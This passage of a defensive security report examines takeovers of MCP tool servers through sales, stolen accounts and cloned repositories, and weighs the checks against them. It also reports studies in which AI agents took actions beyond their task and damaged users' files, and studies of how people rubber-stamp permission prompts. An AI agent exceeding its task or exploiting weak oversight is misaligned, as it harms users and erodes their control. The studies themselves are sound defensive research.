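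Over 30 days, 11.9 percent of servers changed some part of their record and 3.3 percent changed their description. A user with ten typical servers would see about one changed record a month, usually because of an ordinary update. New servers change most often. In a group that Bharti could follow for ten weeks, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth. A change to a server that has been stable for months is therefore more noteworthy than a change to one listed last week.

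Watching only the servers that change often would miss most of those that change later. Bharti ranked servers by their past description changes and checked which of them changed later. Rechecking the top 5 percent would have caught only about 20 percent of the previously listed servers whose descriptions later changed, and about 10 percent once new arrivals were included. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes, which would have meant about 39 descriptions a day, and also checking the whole registry regularly.

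Bharti also found 764 names that disappeared from the registry and came back, 14 of them more than once. Of the 778 returns, 43 had a record that differed in some way, and 12 had a changed description. Most of the others were probably brief technical faults. A returning name could also belong to someone new, though Bharti notes that they would need control of the same namespace. For the 72 percent of names under `io.github`, a stranger might get that control by registering a freed GitHub account name. The 43 changed returns are a sensible place to look for such cases, but hashes can show only that the content changed, not who changed it.

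Bharti owns mcpindex.ai, which scans registry descriptions and now uses the recommended hash check, and so has a commercial interest in the subject. The data and code are public, so other researchers can repeat most of the measurements. A revised version of the paper corrects five claims in the first. The registry descriptions are summaries of up to 100 characters and are separate from the tool descriptions that the model receives. A publisher can change the tool descriptions without changing anything in the registry.

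### Manufactured reputations

A user who learns of a new owner still has to decide whether to trust them. Most will look at the owner's GitHub profile and the project's stars, copies and contributors, all of which an attacker can arrange. Straiker's *SmartLoader Clones Oura Ring MCP to Deploy Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes how criminals did this with a clone of a tool server for the Oura Ring, a sleep and health tracker. Tomek Korbak, an engineer at OpenAI, wrote the genuine server.

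About three months before Straiker's report of February 5, one account made a clean copy of Korbak's repository, and four others copied that copy. Roughly a month later, a new account published a version with malware and listed accounts from that group as contributors, but not Korbak. The attackers also got this version onto MCP Market. Its visible source code matched the original, but the release archive contained an extra file with malware that installed StealC, a program that steals browser passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

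Straiker calls all five copying accounts fake, but at least one of them, `punkpeye`, appears to belong to a real developer. Agentpedia's *Awesome MCP Servers by punkpeye* identifies the account's owner as Frank Fiegel, who maintains a well-known list of tool servers. *punkpeye awesome-mcp-servers*, a short post from April 2025, recommended the list months before the alleged network existed. Fiegel may have copied a repository that was clean at the time. That would make the network smaller than Straiker reported, but it wouldn't affect the finding of malware. Copies by real developers also make a project look respectable.

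Straiker, which sells protection against hostile tool servers, also treats Korbak's absence from the contributor list as proof of a coordinated attack. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because GitHub compiles the list from the project's saved changes. The original author would also be missing from the list if an honest developer uploaded a copy without its history.

The Oura server was an imitation, and Korbak never lost control of the original. But someone who wants to take over a project can also invent supporters, as the people behind Jia Tan apparently did when they pressed Lasse Collin to share control of xz. Socket's *Alert Types Support* rates suspicious GitHub stars as high severity. Outsiders can learn little about a tool server even from genuine stars. Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's stars and the number of weaknesses in its code, and the median server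 had only one star.

### Tools that warn of new owners

*Under New Management* (Frisbie, 2024) describes a free browser extension that regularly checks the developer details of a user's other extensions in the Chrome and Firefox stores and shows a red badge if they change. Frisbie built it because developers constantly receive offers to buy their extensions, and Frisbie believes nearly all of these buyers want to exploit the existing users.

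The Chrome Web Store lists about 9,000 users for *Under New Management*. One reviewer, quoted on Extpose, used the tool to find out which extension was redirecting their web traffic, and learned that its developer had sold it. The reviewer turned to the tool only after the redirects had begun, so it did not prevent the harm. Other reviewers reported occasional false alarms and complained that they had to open the tool to see any changes.

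Frisbie's tool also appears to have stopped working. It was last updated in the Chrome Web Store in April 2024, and a reviewer there wrote in October of that year that notifications had stopped in August. The tool relies on an outside server to look up developer details, because browsers restrict what extensions can do on store pages. If that server stops supplying new data, the user sees no badge, which is also what they see when no extension has changed hands.

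A buyer can also avoid the check by acquiring the store account itself and leaving its details unchanged. LWN, a Linux news site, points out that a project's owner can sell this account even if a wider community owns the code.

The npm alerts cover only some tool servers, because Dependabot checks the packages that a software project declares as dependencies, not the commands in Claude Desktop's configuration file. A client could make similar comparisons itself if it saved the name of the account that published the release, the endpoint's host and the domain's registration date when the server was approved. No single change would justify blocking a server, but a first release from a long-inactive account whose email domain was newly registered would justify a pause.

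Another approach is to delay installing every new release, which works even if nobody notices a change of control. pnpm now waits one day by default. Socket's scanner flagged the malicious node-ipc versions about three minutes after publication, so a one-day delay would have left ample time to remove them.

### Changes that leave no public trace

Outsiders know that Ramen bought Coplay, and with it Unity MCP, only because the companies announced the sale. Some countries publish the names of company directors and major shareholders, but those records don't list GitHub accounts or tool servers. A user would have to know which company to look up and keep checking its records.

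If a maintainer quietly gave someone else her password and second factor, GitHub and npm could see that the logins came from a new device or country, but outsiders could not. Even GitHub and npm would see the same change if she had simply bought a new laptop and moved abroad.

Control of a company's tool server can pass to someone new without a transfer of ownership. Suppose a weather service runs its own tool server and the engineer in charge leaves. Her replacement uses the same company account, build system and signing key. The company is still the publisher, and most users would not expect to approve the server again because of a staffing change. But a different person now decides what the server does, and if the departing engineer kept a copy of a publishing token, she can still release new versions.

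## Which rule would have caught which takeover

Signs of a new owner protect users only if a rule raises an alarm when they appear. The table below shows which of the three rules would have caught each of the main routes to a takeover, if the rules were better than the versions most clients have today. In these better versions, the client has saved the publisher's account number or key and a hash of everything a local server runs, the user has approved a clean version, and a registry, client maker or employer checks for changes of control before it lets a release through. "Yes" means that an alarm would have come before the hostile code ran, whether or not anyone would have understood it.

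| Route | Identity check | Exact-content check | Registry or organisation check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift or sale (event-stream, The Great Suspender) | Yes, if the new owner uses their own account or key | Yes, at the first changed release | Only if somebody reports the transfer or the registry reviews it |
| Adoption (AUR) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if staff review the new maintainer's first update |
| Reclaimed account (PhPass) | Yes, if the client saved a number or key, not a name | Yes, if it saved hashes, because the attacker replaced existing versions | Yes, if the registry compares account numbers |
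| Lapsed domain (ctx, probably node-ipc) | Reliably only with a signing key kept elsewhere | Yes for a local server, no for a remote one | Yes, if it watches for expired domains, as PyPI now does |
| Stolen account (GHAPPIER, LiteLLM) | No, if the thief publishes in the usual way | Yes for a local server, no for a remote one | Rarely before publication |
| Original publisher turns hostile (postmark-mcp) | No | Yes, for users who approved a clean version | Not until somebody finds the harmful code |

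The exact-content check does well here because it raises an alarm for every new version. But it raises the same alarm for Bob's honest bug fix as for a thief's back door, so somebody has to read the code to tell them apart.

Its "yes" also depends on the hash covering everything that runs. In January 2026 SafeDep demonstrated an attack using a script that named another package without pinning its version. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that a reviewer could not have detected the attack, because the harmful version did not exist yet.

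The result in the lapsed-domain row depends on what the client saved. In the ctx attack, even the account number would have matched. In the node-ipc attack, the last releaser's account number would have differed, but a saved list of maintainers would have matched.

### Thefts that leave the identity intact

The GHAPPIER and LiteLLM attackers published through the projects' own release systems, so a client comparing accounts, repositories or workflows would have found nothing wrong. LiteLLM's requirement for a second approval was only a GitHub setting, which the stolen token could change.

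A second signature from a key kept outside GitHub would be harder to get around if users' clients checked it. Even by changing every setting in LiteLLM's repositories, the attacker could not have produced that signature. The drawback is that each release needs a person with the key, who may be asleep or on holiday when users need an urgent fix. A company can share this work among several people, but Alice would have to do it alone.

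Under the exact-content rule, catching a theft depends on a reviewer noticing the malicious code. The extra line in postmark-mcp was easy to spot, but a hurried reviewer could easily miss the GHAPPIER loader in its much larger file.

### Sales that include the keys

Malwarebytes' *Who is to blame for the malicious Barcode Scanner* (2021) describes the sale of Barcode Scanner, an Android app with 10 million installs. LavaBird, a company that trades in apps, said it bought the app on November 23, 2020, and agreed two days later to sell it to an account called The space team. LavaBird gave the buyer the signing key and let it publish updates before the transfer, supposedly to test the key and add its own analytics.

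The buyer's first malicious version appeared around November 27 and another on December 4, both under LavaBird's name. The app moved to the buyer's account on December 7. This timeline relies partly on LavaBird's statements because the buyer, The space team, never replied, but saved store pages confirm which name each version carried.

Checking the signing key would never have raised an alarm. Checking the store account would have raised one when LavaBird bought the app, which was then clean, and a second one ten days after the malware arrived. A user who accepted LavaBird as the new publisher would have received the malware about four days later without being asked again. Google could have reviewed the transfer on December 7, but that was also too late.

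Even when the key changes, the alarm may come long before there is any malicious code to find. Jia Tan published their first release of xz about eleven months before adding the back door. A user who investigated then would have found a helpful developer with a good record, and would probably have approved the new key.

### How many alarms 20 servers would produce

Kraishan's census of the MCP Registry allows a rough estimate of how often each kind of alarm would interrupt a user with 20 installed servers, all with more than one published version. The rates come from records of 8,900 such servers, covering September 2025 to August 2026.

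| What triggers the alarm | Calculation | Result for 20 servers |
|---|---|---|
| The endpoint moves to a different host | 20 × 4.16 percent | About 0.8 servers |
| The description, packages or endpoints change | 20 × 51.09 percent | About 10 servers |
| Any new version appears | 20 × (37,160 ÷ 8,900) | About 84 prompts |

The first two results count servers, some of which changed more than once. The third is an average. A few very frequent publishers raise it, so a typical user would see fewer prompts.

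These are not yearly rates, because a server first listed in June 2026 contributed only its first few months. At least half of the servers that changed made their first change on the day they were published, so many users would have installed them after that change. Servers with several versions make up only 41 percent of the registry. A random 20 servers from the whole registry would include, on average, about 0.3 that moved host and 4 that changed something they advertised.

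Other gaps in the data could mean that the census undercounts alarms. The registry does not record tool definitions, so the census cannot count alarms from a client that checks them against a saved hash. Estimating how often the identity check would raise an alarm requires knowing how often the account behind a server changes. Nobody has published that figure, and a change of host is only a rough substitute.

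Even so, correcting these errors would not eliminate the difference between roughly one alarm and dozens. That difference matters because people seem to read approval requests less carefully as they see more of them.

### How carefully people read approval requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143 (13.6 percent) refused the command. They refused about 17 percent of such commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

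Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because it used these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have had no consequences for them, so they might have been more careful with their own files.

Usage data are consistent with the experiment but harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of Claude's plans. Most prompts concern safe commands, so even a careful reader would approve nearly all of them. Users may also reject a plan because they want something different rather than because they noticed a danger.

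Developers describe themselves as more careful than this. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent that they skim them, and 20.6 percent that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 63.6 percent said they look more closely at an unexpected request, which is a reason to prefer a rule that rarely interrupts them.

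People without a software background also approve many actions they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 such people supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its task. Participants who decided on every action approved 40 percent of those 7. Another group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and approved 67 percent of the excessive actions they were asked about. Some of the excessive actions were mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight.

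The people who wrote rules chose "ask" for 81 percent of them, which put off the decision until the action came up. Many users would probably do the same if MCP clients let them choose among the three approval rules, so the client's default matters more than its list of options.

The wording of a prompt may also help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 unpaid volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. With an ordinary prompt, volunteers approved 55 percent of the unsafe requests. Another group approved 24 percent with a prompt that restated the user's original limits and summarized the action's effects. That group's median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and it also approved slightly fewer safe requests.

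Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. A plain log with the same facts as the summary brought unsafe approvals down to 32.5 percent, and the study was too small to show that the summary worked better. For tool servers, a prompt that now asks only "Update `weather-notes` to 1.4.3?" could also show that Alice published the last 14 versions, that a week-old account published this one, and that the server can read the user's notes folder.

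Some users never see a prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31 of the 105, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

### Letting known publishers through after a delay

These results favour a combined rule that saves the user's attention for new publishers and handles ordinary updates by waiting:

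```
When a new version of a local server appears:
    if the publisher's key or account number has changed:
        keep the old version, and ask the user
    else if the release has weaker publishing evidence than the last:
        keep the old version, and ask the user
    else if the release is less than 7 days old:
        keep the old version, and check again tomorrow
    else if the registry has withdrawn the release:
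        keep the old version
    else:
        install it without asking
```

Parts of this rule already exist in pnpm, which has a one-day delay that users can extend to a week. The main addition would be a check for a new owner.

The delay helps most where the identity check fails. A thief with a stolen account usually has to act before the owner notices, and malware in a popular package tends to attract attention quickly. New owners can wait out the delay, but many of them have to publish under a new account or key, which the identity check can detect.

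| Hostile release | Time until removal or first public report | Delay that would have been long enough |
|---|---|---|
| GHAPPIER's working version | 36 minutes | 1 day |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI | Under 2 hours | 1 day |
| postmark-mcp 1.0.16 | Up to 8 days | 14 days, perhaps 7 |
| ctx | 10 days | 14 days |
| Barcode Scanner 1.67 | 24 days | More than 3 weeks |
| xz 5.6.0 | More than 4 weeks | More than 4 weeks |

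The developer William Woodruff counted ten other supply chain attacks, eight of which had windows of less than a week, according to *package managers need to cool down* (2026). By his count, a 14-day wait would have stopped all but one. *on dependency cooldowns* (2025) objects that nobody knows how attackers would behave if everybody waited. They could, for example, make their malware sleep for two weeks. A scanner might still find the sleeping code, but victims would have no symptoms to report.

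*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* raises another objection, that people who wait depend on others to install first and get hurt. This is only partly true, because security companies scan new packages without waiting for victims, as Socket did with node-ipc. The essay proposes that the registry hold every new release for a few days and notify the maintainers. Then nobody would have to go first, and Alice would learn about a release she had not made. A thief who also controlled her email could hide the notice from her, but not from her co-maintainers.

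A client could skip the wait when an independent vulnerability database confirms that the release fixes a known flaw, so that security fixes aren't delayed. The publisher's word should not be enough, since an attacker could describe malware as an urgent fix.

Few projects have chosen to delay updates so far. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) looked at 1,462 popular repositories that used GitHub's update service. Of these, 135 (9 percent) turned on a delay in the ten months after the service began to offer one. They usually chose seven days, and few set different delays for different kinds of update. A client maker who wants users to wait would therefore do better to build in one sensible delay than to offer many settings.

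The combined rule would still have let Barcode Scanner through, because the key matched and the malware stayed hidden for longer than a week. It would also miss a publisher who turns hostile and goes unnoticed. Tanaka and colleagues mention earlier cases in which the legitimate maintainers of colors, faker and node-ipc published destructive updates in protest. A client also cannot delay updates to a remote server, because it never receives the server's program.

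### Limiting what each server can reach

Since some takeovers will pass every check, the remaining defence is to give each server so little access that a hostile owner gains little. The potential harm is growing because a larger share of tool usage now involves tools that change something outside the conversation, such as a file or an account. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* cites an analysis of 177,436 published tools by Stein, which found that this share rose from 27 to 65 percent between November 2024 and February 2026.

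Many servers also offer more tools than their users need. GitHub's official server has over 90, according to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), and most client applications give users no easy way to choose a safe subset. Almost all clients turn on new tools automatically. If a new owner added a tool for deleting repositories, the agent could use it immediately.

In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) built a system that gives each server a manifest listing the files, network addresses and secrets it may use, and blocks access to everything else. They tested whether software could write these manifests from the code of 296 popular servers. They sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' developers, and those who replied judged 80.9 percent correct as written. Enforcing the manifests added 0.6 milliseconds on average and required no changes to the servers.

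A manifest for `weather-notes` would limit the server to one folder and the address of a forecast service. If a thief published a version like the malicious ctx, it could still read any password the user had given the server, but could not send it to the thief's address. A list of permitted addresses would probably also have stopped the GHAPPIER loader from fetching the rest of its malware.

postmark-mcp would have been harder to contain. Its job was to send email through Postmark, and the stolen copies went out the same way. Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that access control cannot stop misuse of a permission that the server needs. Only a narrower rule, such as a list of approved recipients, would have blocked the extra address, and a company that emails new customers every day could not keep such a list.

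Credentials need limits too, especially for remote servers, which no sandbox on the user's machine can contain. A user can give each server its own key, restrict that key to one task and set it to expire soon. Wang notes that LiteLLM had not limited its agent platform's token in this way. A token that could only propose code changes would have given the attacker far less access.

All of this makes agents less useful. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability. If the 80.9 percent figure held for a user with 20 servers, about four of them would start with a wrong manifest. A missing permission breaks the server, and the user may then allow everything. Each request for a new permission also gives the user another prompt to read.

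Some servers need broad access to be useful. A browser server that can open only ten approved websites is little help with research, and a gateway such as LiteLLM has to hold the keys to the services it connects. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 58.9 percent of practitioners said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. That protects them from another server like postmark-mcp, but it also prevents their agents from answering email.
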